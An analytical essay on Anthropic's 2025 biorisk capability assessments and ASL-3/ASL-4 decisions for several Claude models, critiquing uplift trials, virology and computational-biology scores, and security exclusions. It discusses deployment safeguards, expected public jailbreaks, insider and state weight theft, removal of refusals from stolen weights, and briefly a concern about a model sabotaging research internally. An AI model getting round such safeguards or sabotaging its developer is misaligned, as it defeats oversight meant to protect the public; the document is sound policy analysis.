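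For a rule-out, Anthropic also has to show that the model is far enough below the limit to leave room for later improvements in prompting, tools and finetuning. A model just under the limit has almost no room.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had relied heavily on the critical errors in participants' plans. Participants with Opus 4 still made such errors, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them than the control group. This result, together with the red-teamers' warnings and the virology scores, weakened the argument that had cleared the previous model.

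Anthropic was arguably too cautious. The company regards a written plan as a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and manual skill. Yet it set the uplift limit for the written trial at about the level its analysis suggested for real-world risk, and called this a conservative choice. If help with planning translates poorly into help with laboratory work, an uplift of 2.53 in the written trial could mean very little in practice. But Anthropic did not know how well it translates, and its best estimate came from a probabilistic model. Because the rule puts the burden of proof on the company, that uncertainty counts in favor of ASL-3.

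### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic needed a rule-out for Sonnet 4 because it wanted to release the model under the baseline protections. The planning trial supported this well. The Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% and would have needed 70% to reach an uplift of 2.8, a much wider gap than Opus 4's. Deloitte's red-teamers also found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared, and plainly weaker than Opus 4.

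The rest of the case was weaker. Anthropic usually takes the highest score from any snapshot, but participants in the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that the company thought was probably less capable than the released model. It planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its conclusion.

Both virology scores were in the middle zone that calls for more testing, so they did not rule anything out either. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, which is true but is not a rule-out. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic went further, writing that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". The uplift trial supports this description, but the virology tasks do not.

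Sonnet 4 was still probably the safer of the two models by a clear margin. It trailed Opus 4 in the trial, in red-teaming and on both virology tasks. The evidence does not establish whether the line between ASL-2 and ASL-3 belonged between these two models or somewhere below both.

### What the ASL-3 Standard added

For deployment, Anthropic backed up its real-time classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, with slower offline monitoring. It also offered payments for jailbreaks that get past the classifiers, used outside firms to look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets, and set up procedures for patching the ones it finds. Some vetted organizations can get exemptions for legitimate work. For security, Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. Besides the limits on outgoing data, they include requiring a second person to approve access to model weights and allowing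 only approved programs to run on staff computers. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the 5% minimum it had expected the standard to require.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the standard as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It did not promise that these measures would stop every attack, and it expected that highly effective public jailbreaks might be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

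Anthropic also designed the measures around a non-expert attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. That attacker would have to keep a jailbreak working for a long time, which gives the company many chances to notice and respond. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough, as it could be for a state program stuck on a single step. If Opus 4 could provide such help, the deployment safeguards would be poorly suited to preventing it.

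### What the ASL-4 rule-out allowed

The follow-up assessment allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 without first writing and meeting an ASL-4 Standard. It also justified a deliberate gap in the company's security.

The ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic excluded both because further testing should confirm that the model would not help them. According to Perrigo, Anthropic still judged itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attacks when it launched Opus 4, but aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

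The argument is sensible up to a point. Stopping a determined intelligence service is extremely expensive, and there is less reason to do it if the stolen model would add nothing to what the service's government can already do. But the danger from theft by a state depends on both how likely the theft is and how much the model would help the state. The security standard does not address the likelihood of such a theft, so the argument depends entirely on how much the model would help.

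Underestimating Opus 4's usefulness to novices would do less damage than underestimating its usefulness to states, because Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring and security would still hinder a novice. A state that stole the weights could run the model on its own computers without Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring, and could train away its refusals. If Anthropic discovered the error later, it could add safeguards to its own service, but they would not affect the stolen copy.

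The RSP's wording makes the gap somewhat wider. It leaves states out of the security standard because the model would not "meaningfully" increase their ability to do harm, but the CBRN-4 threshold is whether the model would "substantially" uplift their weapons development. A model could fall well short of substantial uplift and still meaningfully help a state's weapons program. The assessment would then rule out CBRN-4, even though the stated reason for leaving states out of the security standard would be false.

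It is also hard to assess what a thief could do with the weights. A capability assessment has to allow for future improvements that are "widely accessible", which Anthropic limited in a footnote to techniques that don't require large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. That limit is reasonable for an ordinary attacker, but a state weapons program might have both, including unpublished results from its own past work that it could use to train the model. The policy separately requires testers to consider the resources of a realistic attacker, but Anthropic could not reproduce a state's secret data.

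A state could also leak or sell the model's weights. Anthropic had not ruled out that an unprotected Opus 4 would significantly help novices, so this could create the CBRN-3 danger even if the state gained nothing for its own program. The CBRN-4 rule-out does not cover this route. In its safeguards report, Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would steal the weights and make an unprotected version widely available, because theft would be very hard for "the vast majority of attackers" and the thief would have to distribute the model without Anthropic finding out and getting it shut down. The first reason does not apply to the states that the security standard leaves out.

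### The change for insiders

On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic widened the exclusion. Version 2.1 of the RSP had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 Security Standard. Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, even those with no connection to a state.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard no longer has to stop these insiders, although they are the employees best placed to steal the weights. It still covers basic insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it.

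Anthropic explained which dangers ASL-3 is meant to address. It considered CBRN-3 dangerous mainly because many people could get access to an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought the relatively small number of employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, it was more worried about sabotage by the model itself inside the company.

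This is a fair argument about the number of possible thieves, but a single employee who sold the weights to a criminal group, or published them, could give many people an unguarded model at once. Anthropic did not say how many employees have or can request the relevant access, so outsiders cannot check how small the group is.

The practical effect may have been modest. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights applies to insiders of every kind, and its limits on outgoing data would also slow down a thief with full access. It also listed compromised staff devices and the coercion of employees among the attacks it had considered. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to improve its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, though the standard it had to meet in the meantime had changed.

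The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic relaxed the security requirement on May 14, eight days before it first had to rely on it, which raises the suspicion that it could not have met the original version. It may have had controls that met the old standard too. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" to a footnote and did not explain the timing. The revision also made it more important that the CBRN-4 rule-out was correct, because the standard no longer covered a state recruiting an employee at all, and that is an obvious way to obtain the model weights.

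### Epoch AI's criticism

Three weeks after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies' biological tests. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not exclude it.

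Ho and Berg criticized Anthropic partly for not publishing the grading rubric for its planning trial or how it derived its limits. They also questioned the uplift limit of 5. The assisted group would have to score 125% to reach it, the same ceiling problem as in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial. They were also unsure how to calculate the "raw uplift" of 0.8 that Anthropic gave as an alternative sign of significant additional risk.

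The arithmetic supports them. They suggested two readings of raw uplift. The first divides the difference between the groups' scores by the assisted group's score, so 0.8 is equivalent to an uplift of 5. The second is the difference between the two scores, so 0.8 would require the assisted group to score 105%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no result in the Opus 4 trial could have met Anthropic's standard for significant additional risk under either reading.

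Some of the secrecy is justified because a detailed rubric for a weapons plan would help someone write one. Anthropic said it shared its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment testers, which helps, but the public still can't check the result. Publishing the maximum possible score would hardly be dangerous. Ho and Berg pointed out that readers must largely take such tests on trust, even though companies have an incentive to underreport risks that would bring extra restrictions. They also credited Anthropic for publishing more than its competitors, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

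Ho and Berg also disagreed with Anthropic about one of those tests, the virology questions with images. Anthropic called it "saturated" because its models had scored above the expert average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model was then only 43.8%. The two sides used the word differently. The test could no longer rule out expert-level knowledge, which is what Anthropic used it for, but it still had plenty of room to measure progress.

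Ho and Berg's most substantial objection was that the tests involved no laboratory work. Skeptics of the danger from AI argue that the main obstacles to a biological weapon are physical, such as hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. None of Anthropic's published tests measured how well a novice with Claude could do the physical work. Ho and Berg thought some skeptics overstated the importance of hands-on skill, but expected that only laboratory trials could settle the question.

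Anthropic answered part of this in September 2025. In 2024, it had run a pilot study in a real laboratory, with eight people doing basic tasks, and saw no uplift from Claude. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people think. The pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to support much of a conclusion either way. Anthropic said it was helping to pay for a larger study.

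The best evidence so far comes from a trial that began about a month after the Opus 4 launch. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked individually on five laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for demanding virology work.

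In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong technical details that novices could not correct. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

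These results contrast sharply with those of tests done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed people with only the internet, and sometimes even experts. One of the laboratory trial's authors, in an account published by the evaluation organization METR (2026), also contrasts the trial's results with models' own scores. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

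The trial therefore supports the suspicion that Anthropic's written tests exaggerated how much Opus 4 could help a novice in practice. But it doesn't rule out CBRN-3, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also had 39 four-hour sessions, whereas Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 gives an attacker up to a year. If Anthropic had had these results in May 2025, it might have been less worried about Opus 4, but it would still have had trouble showing that the model was safely below the threshold.

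The trial is much less reassuring about CBRN-4. Its participants failed largely because they lacked the training to use the models' advice and notice its errors. A state program has laboratories and trained staff, so the physical obstacles that Ho and Berg described would not hinder it in the same way.

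## What tests supported the rule-out for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1?

Anthropic used three tests to rule out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4: a set of questions on creative biology, six computational biology tasks, and two days of questioning by one expert. Only the computational tasks had a numerical cutoff, and Opus 4 fell below it on four of the six. On the other two tests, Anthropic relied mainly on Opus 4 doing about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic considered far from the threshold. Anthropic then used Opus 4 as the reference model for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025.

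All three tests concern biology, although CBRN-4 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Test | Who built or ran it | What it measures | Threshold | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | SecureBio | Unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless biological agents | None, but a score on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as weak evidence for a rule-out | Average of 0.45, against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
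| Short-horizon computational biology | Faculty, with Anthropic | Multi-step analysis and design with specialist software | A lower and an upper bound for each task | Clearly below the lower bound on four of six tasks |
| Expert red-teaming | One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity | Whether the model would help experts develop novel biological threats | None, only a written assessment | Some uplift in at least one place, similar overall to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

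### Creative biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wrote questions that require the kind of unusual knowledge a scientist would need to engineer biological agents in creative ways. The questions involve only harmless agents, because a test about real weapons could reveal dangerous information. This restriction makes the test less relevant to the threshold, and Anthropic considered the questions "weak proxies" for developing novel weapons.

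Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with margins of 0.08 to 0.1. Anthropic concluded that it had weak evidence against a large increase in ability.

Anthropic could not conclude more because it had no basis for deciding what score would be worrying, although it expected a model that did poorly to be unable to help with creative weapons development. It also had no human scores for comparison, only a guess by SecureBio's researchers that experts would get about 10%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 a preliminary result of 14% for people with biology PhDs on some of the questions.

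By either figure, all three models scored well above human experts. A rule-out test is useful when a model fails it, and these models did not. Because the questions are so indirect, the high scores don't show that the models could help design a weapon, but they do mean the test is useful only for comparing models with each other.

The test is imprecise even for that. Opus 4 scored 0.04 higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give or take about 0.13 if the margins on the two scores are independent. That is consistent with Opus 4 being better by as much as 0.17, or about two-fifths of the older model's score. A question-by-question comparison might have been more precise, but Anthropic did not publish one. It also did not specify how far above 0.41 a model could score and still be "on par".

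### The average or the best attempt

The models' answers varied a lot from one attempt to the next. When Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4's score rose from 0.45 to 0.81 and Sonnet 4's from 0.37 to 0.74. Anthropic preferred the average as a measure of risk because the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker with 30 answers would not know which were correct.

This is a good reason when the attacker is a novice, but CBRN-4 is about state programs with expert teams. A team that can recognize good answers gets more out of an unreliable model. With Opus 4, a team would score 0.45 on average if it chose answers at random, 0.81 if it always recognized the best one, and about 0.63 if it found the best one half the time and otherwise chose at random.

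Anthropic's choice is still partly defensible. Experts who would score 10% or 14% by themselves may not be good at spotting a correct answer. Going through 30 answers to every question is also slow, and the best-of-30 score gives full credit for a lucky guess or a grader's mistake. But recognizing a good idea is usually easier than coming up with it, and a state program has laboratories where it can test a shortlist. Its scientists could also ask the same question many times and look for answers that recur. The most suitable figure for a state program is probably between 0.45 and 0.81, but Anthropic did not measure it.

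Anthropic used a more cautious measure for CBRN-3, the threshold about novices, than for CBRN-4, the threshold about experts. In the CBRN-3 tests, it scored the model on its best result in five attempts at the long virology tasks.

In the cybersecurity section of the same system card, Anthropic wrote that a high success rate over repeated attempts to attack a network might not help novices directly, but that a model's ability to explore and test hypotheses "could meaningfully augment expert capabilities". The comparison with biology isn't exact, because a hacker often finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while a biologist may need weeks of laboratory work. Checking therefore takes more time and resources in biology, but a state program can do more of it than most attackers can.

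The best-of-30 score would not have reversed the rule-out, because the test has no passing score. The score would have been more useful if Anthropic had also published the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers know that the two models' average answers were about equally good, but not whether Opus 4's best answers were better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

### Computational biology

Anthropic developed the six computational tasks with Faculty, an AI company. In each one, the model had to carry out several steps of analysis or design related to pathogens, with access to specialist software and large databases, and to find and fix its own mistakes. Graders used a continuous scale that gave partial credit, so that a model could take different approaches. Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks measured uplift less directly than a trial with people would, but they covered skills a model would need to speed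 up pathogen research significantly.

Outside partners helped choose two bounds for each task. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 explains that a model scoring below the lower bound is clearly unable to do the task, and one scoring above the upper bound is succeeding at it. A score between the bounds is inconclusive. Anthropic did not specify in May 2025 which statistic had to stay below the lower bound, but its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, specified the average.

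Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the tasks. On the other two, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs for Task 2 were above the lower bound, as were a "substantial number" for Task 4. After Anthropic staff and specialists at Faculty read the models' work, Anthropic judged that both Claude 4 models were still "substantially far away" from helping to accelerate this kind of research.

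This is better evidence than the creative biology scores because Opus 4 failed most of the tasks. The tasks are also short compared with the projects of a weapons program. A model that cannot complete a short task when given the right software is unlikely to complete a longer one that includes the same work.

Failure on four tasks is good evidence that Opus 4 was not a competent computational biologist in general, but a state program with its own specialists does not need one. It might want help with one step where they are stuck. If that step resembled Task 2 or Task 4, the four failures would be weak evidence that Opus 4 could not help. Anthropic also described Opus 4 as unable to "consistently" execute the tasks, and a team that can check results doesn't need the model to succeed every time.

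Anthropic also reported a small amount of data leakage in the tasks. On some, a model could get a very high score by finding the answer in published research or recalling it from training, without doing the analysis. Anthropic discounted such successes because it wanted to know whether a model could help with novel work.

Leakage makes the four failures somewhat more convincing, because the models failed even though a shortcut may have been available. It might also explain the high scores on Tasks 2 and 4, which most needed explaining, but this has not been established. Anthropic did not identify the affected tasks in May. In September, it attributed some high-scoring attempts on Task 5 to leakage, including attempts by Opus 4, although Task 5 was one of the four tasks on which Opus 4 had fallen below the bar.

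Whether Anthropic should ignore answers that come from existing research is also debatable. CBRN-4 includes a substantial acceleration of existing processes, and a program could save time by having a model find a published solution. But its scientists could search the same literature themselves, as they could in 2023, the policy's reference year, so the benefit would probably be modest unless the answer was very hard to find.

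### Expert red-teaming

In the third test, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing the conception and design of biological weapons with several helpful-only snapshots of the model. The expert looked for points where it got stuck or went wrong, and wrote a detailed report on whether releasing the model would "meaningfully uplift experts" in developing novel threats.

Anthropic summarized the answer as "unlikely to uplift experts to a substantially concerning degree". The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

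The expert was to assess whether the model would help in a meaningful way, but Anthropic reported a weaker finding, that it probably would not help to a substantially concerning degree. That finding fits the wording of CBRN-4, but not Anthropic's stricter reason for leaving state attackers out of its security standard, which was that the model would not meaningfully help them. "Some uplift" in one place might be meaningful, depending on the place, which Anthropic understandably did not publish.

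This was the only ASL-4 test in which a person with relevant expertise used the model, so it came closest to the situation that CBRN-4 describes. An expert can follow up on a promising answer and notice when a confident one is wrong, which an automated test can't do. But the test used one expert for two days, while a state program employs people with many specialties and might use a model for months or years. Anthropic had given Deloitte's staff three days for the easier question of whether the model helps novices. There was no comparison group of experts working without Claude, so the expert had to estimate the uplift from experience.

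The expert's opinion also differed from that of the outside testers who had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from earlier models. Anthropic wrote that the model had "significantly improved capabilities" in the areas its policy covers, yet its summary of the ASL-4 red-teaming concluded that Opus 4 "did not represent an overall advance in model capabilities". Both findings could be correct if the improvements mostly helped people carry out known procedures and did little for the design of new weapons, but one person's two days with the model are not enough to establish that.

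The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute also jointly tested Opus 4 before its release, including for CBRN risks. Anthropic did not report their findings in the system card, so the public can't use them to check the expert's view.

### When similarity to an earlier model is good evidence

Much of the case for Opus 4 was a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic was confident that 3.7 Sonnet was far from CBRN-4, and Opus 4 seemed about as capable in the relevant respects, so it was probably far from CBRN-4 too.

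Relying on an earlier model's safety evidence is reasonable in principle. Engineers routinely rely on the record of an earlier design when they change it only slightly, and assessing every new model from scratch would be wasteful. But the argument depends on good evidence that the earlier model was safe, and on a comparison precise enough to detect an improvement that would matter. If the comparison is less precise, the earlier model has to be further below the threshold.

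There was little published evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far from ASL-4. Its own system card listed only ASL-3 biology tests. Anthropic later judged it far from ASL-4 in the Claude 4 system card, but the only published test results that could support this on their own were its four failures on the computational tasks. Opus 4 failed the same four tasks, so comparing the two models added little evidence about Opus 4's distance from the threshold. The comparison mainly gave Anthropic some reason to think that nothing dramatic had changed since February.

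Opus 4 had also given novices more help in the planning trial than the other model had, so Anthropic could not argue that the two models were similar in general. It had to argue that Opus 4 was no better at helping experts, and had to rely on the few tests aimed at experts to show this. The claim is plausible, because novices and experts need different things.

In discussing the creative biology test, Anthropic also warned that comparing each model with the one before can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, so it did not treat the test as strong evidence for a rule-out.

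The average score rose by almost half over a year, in small steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Opus 4.1 averaged 0.48. Anthropic then reported 0.524 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 0.603 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No step was larger than 0.08, which is about the margin of error on a single score in 2025. Anthropic described the first three steps as "generally comparable" scores, "minimal improvements" and a "slight increase", and only the last as "substantial".

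These results show that each model in a series can resemble the one before it while the last is clearly better than the first. They don't show that any of these models crossed CBRN-4, because no score on the test corresponds to the threshold. The simplest precaution is to compare every new model with the same earlier model. Anthropic named a fixed reference in May 2025, when it defined weak evidence for a rule-out as performance on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By September, it had changed this to performance on par with "previous Claude models", a standard that rises with each release.

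### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic relied even more on similarity for Claude Opus 4.1, which it described as an incremental improvement on Opus 4. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 by either of the RSP's two criteria, so the policy did not require new tests.

Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4, so it plausibly did not have six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Anthropic gave no estimate of the increase in effective compute, so outsiders have to rely on its claim that the increase was less than fourfold.

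Unlike the creative biology comparison, the RSP's rule usefully measures progress from the last comprehensive assessment rather than the last release. If Anthropic had followed Opus 4.1 with more small updates, it would have had to compare each one with Opus 4, and their combined improvements would eventually have required a new assessment.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway and focused on ruling out ASL-4. It used only automated tests, which are quick and easy to repeat. It ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, and it did not arrange new pre-release tests by its government partners. It considered the partners' earlier work on Opus 4 still relevant.

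Of the three tests that had supported the rule-out for Opus 4, this left two:

- On the computational tasks, Opus 4.1 improved slightly on two of the six. It remained below the lower bound on the same number of tasks as Opus 4, four.
- On creative biology, it averaged 0.48, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4, with a margin of 0.09 on each score.

The second figure for Opus 4 differs from the 0.45 Anthropic first published in May. Anthropic did not explain the change in the addendum, and it gave the score as 0.45 again in September. It may have rerun the test for the August comparison, since some other Opus 4 scores also changed by about a point.

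The discrepancy does not change the verdict, because gains of 0.01 and 0.03 are both well within the margin of error, but it makes the gradual rise harder to see. Anthropic reported gains of 0.04 and then 0.01 at the two releases, for a total of 0.05, although the score had risen by 0.07 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a company remeasures the old model at each release, the reported gains can leave out part of the increase.

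Elicitation was also a problem on one of the long virology tasks, which are CBRN-3 tests. Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 on it, compared with 0.72 for Opus 4. In the addendum, Anthropic attributed Opus 4.1's slightly lower scores to expected fluctuations. A month later, Anthropic explained that the virology score was lower because it had not used a helpful-only model for that test. Opus 4.1 may therefore have been no worse than Opus 4 at the task.

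Anthropic did not specify in the addendum whether it used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1 for the two ASL-4 tests. If it did not, refusals were unlikely to have much effect on the creative biology questions, which are about harmless agents. But refusals could have lowered scores on the computational tasks, which involve pathogens and were the only test with a fixed threshold that Opus 4.1 had to stay below.

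Anthropic wrote that it presented the results next to those of earlier models partly to "support our argument" that the improvements were incremental. That is an odd purpose for a safety test, which should be able to show that the argument is wrong. The computational tasks could do this to some extent, since a large jump would probably have appeared in their results. But without red-teaming, Anthropic had no new evidence on whether an expert would find Opus 4.1 more useful than Opus 4, so it relied on one expert's two days with Opus 4.

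## Why was the rule-out less clear for Claude Opus 4.5?

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4 capabilities for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two months later, it called the CBRN-4 rule-out for Claude Opus 4.5 "less clear" than it would like. This was partly because Opus 4.5 was a better model. Anthropic also tested it harder, in a trial where experts scored almost twice as high with the model as without it. Anthropic admitted that it didn't know enough about state weapons programs to be sure what such results meant.

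| Model | Released | Standard | Tests aimed at CBRN-4 | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | Two automated tests | "Confidently" ruled out |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Automated tests, as a precaution | "Clearly below Claude Sonnet 4" on all of them |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | Three automated tests, an expert uplift trial and two rounds of red-teaming | Does not cross the threshold, but "less clear" |

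### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 because, as with Opus 4, it could not clearly rule out CBRN-3. The evidence for ASL-3 protections had grown since May. Anthropic reported scores of 89% and 88% on the two long virology tasks, both above the 80% rule-in threshold.

Anthropic did much less CBRN-4 testing on Sonnet 4.5 than it had on Opus 4. It judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" under the RSP, so the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran the creative biology questions and the six computational biology tasks, but no uplift trial or red-teaming by outside experts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.48 on the creative biology questions, the same as Claude Opus 4.1, so the computational tasks were the main evidence.

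Those tasks gave weaker support for a rule-out than before. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had scored below the lower bound on four of the six, but Sonnet 4.5 did so clearly on only three. On two others, some of its outputs were above the lower bound, and Anthropic reported only that the averages were below the upper bound. Under Anthropic's rule, an average counts toward a rule-out only if it is below the lower bound. Anthropic nevertheless described the model as "well below" its rule-out thresholds. In the same sentence, it wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was "trending towards" the ability to help accelerate computational work on pathogens, which fits the results better.

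Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was an easier case. Anthropic wanted to release it under ASL-2, which required ruling out CBRN-3. Once Anthropic had done that, the RSP did not require a separate CBRN-4 assessment. Anthropic ran its ASL-4 tests anyway and reported that Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on every one, but it did not publish the scores. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, states that the model posed "only limited risks" in the production of CBRN weapons.

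The CBRN-3 results for Haiku 4.5 were mixed. Anthropic found it clearly weaker than Sonnet 4 on three of five tests. It scored 76% on one of the two long virology tasks, higher than Sonnet 4, and 17% on the other. Anthropic decided that the results were good enough taken together. That decision has little bearing on CBRN-4, because Haiku 4.5 trailed a model that Anthropic already considered far from that threshold.

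### The expert uplift trial

Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a comprehensive assessment, explaining that the model's strong performance called for one. About six months had also passed since the assessment of Opus 4, and the RSP requires a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements.

The most important new evidence was an uplift trial with experts, the first that Anthropic had published for CBRN-4. Its earlier published trials had measured help to people without special expertise. In this one, participants with PhD-level expertise had four days to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Anthropic chose the task to represent the highly specialized knowledge needed to work with catastrophic biological agents. The control group could use only the internet, and the other group could also use Opus 4.5. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring rubric.

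Before the trial, Anthropic registered two thresholds for the group with the model. Averaging more than twice the control group's score, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". Anthropic published the results alongside those of two older models. The control averages in the table are calculated by dividing each assisted score by its uplift.

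| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 40.3% | 49.8% | 66.8% |
| Control group's average | About 31% | About 27% | About 34% |
| Uplift | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Gain in percentage points | About 10 | About 22 | About 33 |
| Average critical failures with the model | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 stayed within both limits, but only just within the first. If the assisted group had averaged one percentage point more, or the control group about half a point less, the uplift would have reached 2. Anthropic's description of the trial does not give the number of participants, but few trials of this kind are precise enough to detect a difference of half a point. The result is best read as an uplift of about 2, with no real evidence of whether the true figure is above or below the limit.

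The ratio also makes the improvement since Opus 4 look smaller than it may have been. Both groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the new one. Anthropic attributed the higher control score in the new trial to the extra time, and compared each model with its own control group. That is the right comparison, but the same gain in points gives a smaller ratio when the control score is higher. Between the two trials, the uplift ratio increased by only 8%, while the gain in percentage points increased by almost half. The longer trial may also explain some of the larger gain, since participants had more time to question the model. A state program has far more than four days, so the longer trial is probably more relevant.

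The critical failures are the best reason to accept the rule-out. Anthropic noted that even one would probably make a protocol non-viable, and the assisted experts averaged almost six. It therefore called its limits "highly conservative", and added that success at writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success at carrying one out. The experts' errors are more reassuring than those in the novice trials, because the experts had the training to notice mistakes and still left them in.

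But the protocols in this trial were first drafts. A weapons program could try one, see where it failed and go back to the model with the result. The number of failures also fell by about 2.6 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and another drop half that size would bring the next model to the limit.

Anthropic asked more virologists for feedback on the trial and wrote that it might change the limits as it learned more. This is reasonable for a new test, but it makes the limits less useful to outsiders, who can't tell in advance whether Anthropic will treat a future result above 2 as a warning or as a reason to raise the limit.

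The trial also casts doubt on part of the earlier case for Opus 4. In May, Anthropic had relied heavily on the finding that Opus 4 was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the ways that matter to experts. In the later trials, Opus 4 raised experts' scores by 82% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 32%, so the claim of similarity looks wrong, at least for this kind of task. Opus 4 was still below the limit of 2, so the verdict can stand, but the model was closer to the limit than "significantly far away" suggests.

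### The other tests

The bioinformatics test was new as well. It measures whether a model can process raw DNA or RNA sequencing data and answer biological questions about it. Anthropic took the workflows from published papers, and experts wrote questions about the intermediate and final results. The test has no specific connection to weapons, but Anthropic reasoned that a model that cannot speed up experts' work in basic biology is unlikely to cross the CBRN-4 threshold.

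Opus 4.5 scored 0.737 on the full test. On a subset of the tasks, it scored 0.732, while people with relevant PhDs averaged 0.623. Because the model outperformed these experts, the test could no longer help rule anything out. Anthropic wrote that it was "unable to rule out that Claude performs below human experts", but presumably meant that it could not show that Claude performs below them.

Anthropic then argued that the improvement over the human score was modest, so Opus 4.5 did not represent a significant acceleration in bioinformatics. The argument is weak because the test measures accuracy, not speed. A model that is as accurate as an expert could save a lot of time if it finishes in minutes what takes the expert a day. How much it saves depends on how long someone needs to check the work, and Anthropic did not report measurements of the time saved or the checking time.

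The two older automated tests changed little:

- On creative biology, Opus 4.5 scored 0.524, up from 0.488 for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic called the increase slight. All these scores are far above the 14% that biology PhDs averaged on a subset of the questions.
- On computational biology, the model crossed the lower bound on three of the six tasks, the same three that earlier models had already crossed. In its summary of the results, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 "continued to perform below the rule-out threshold" on this test, which is true of only half of it.

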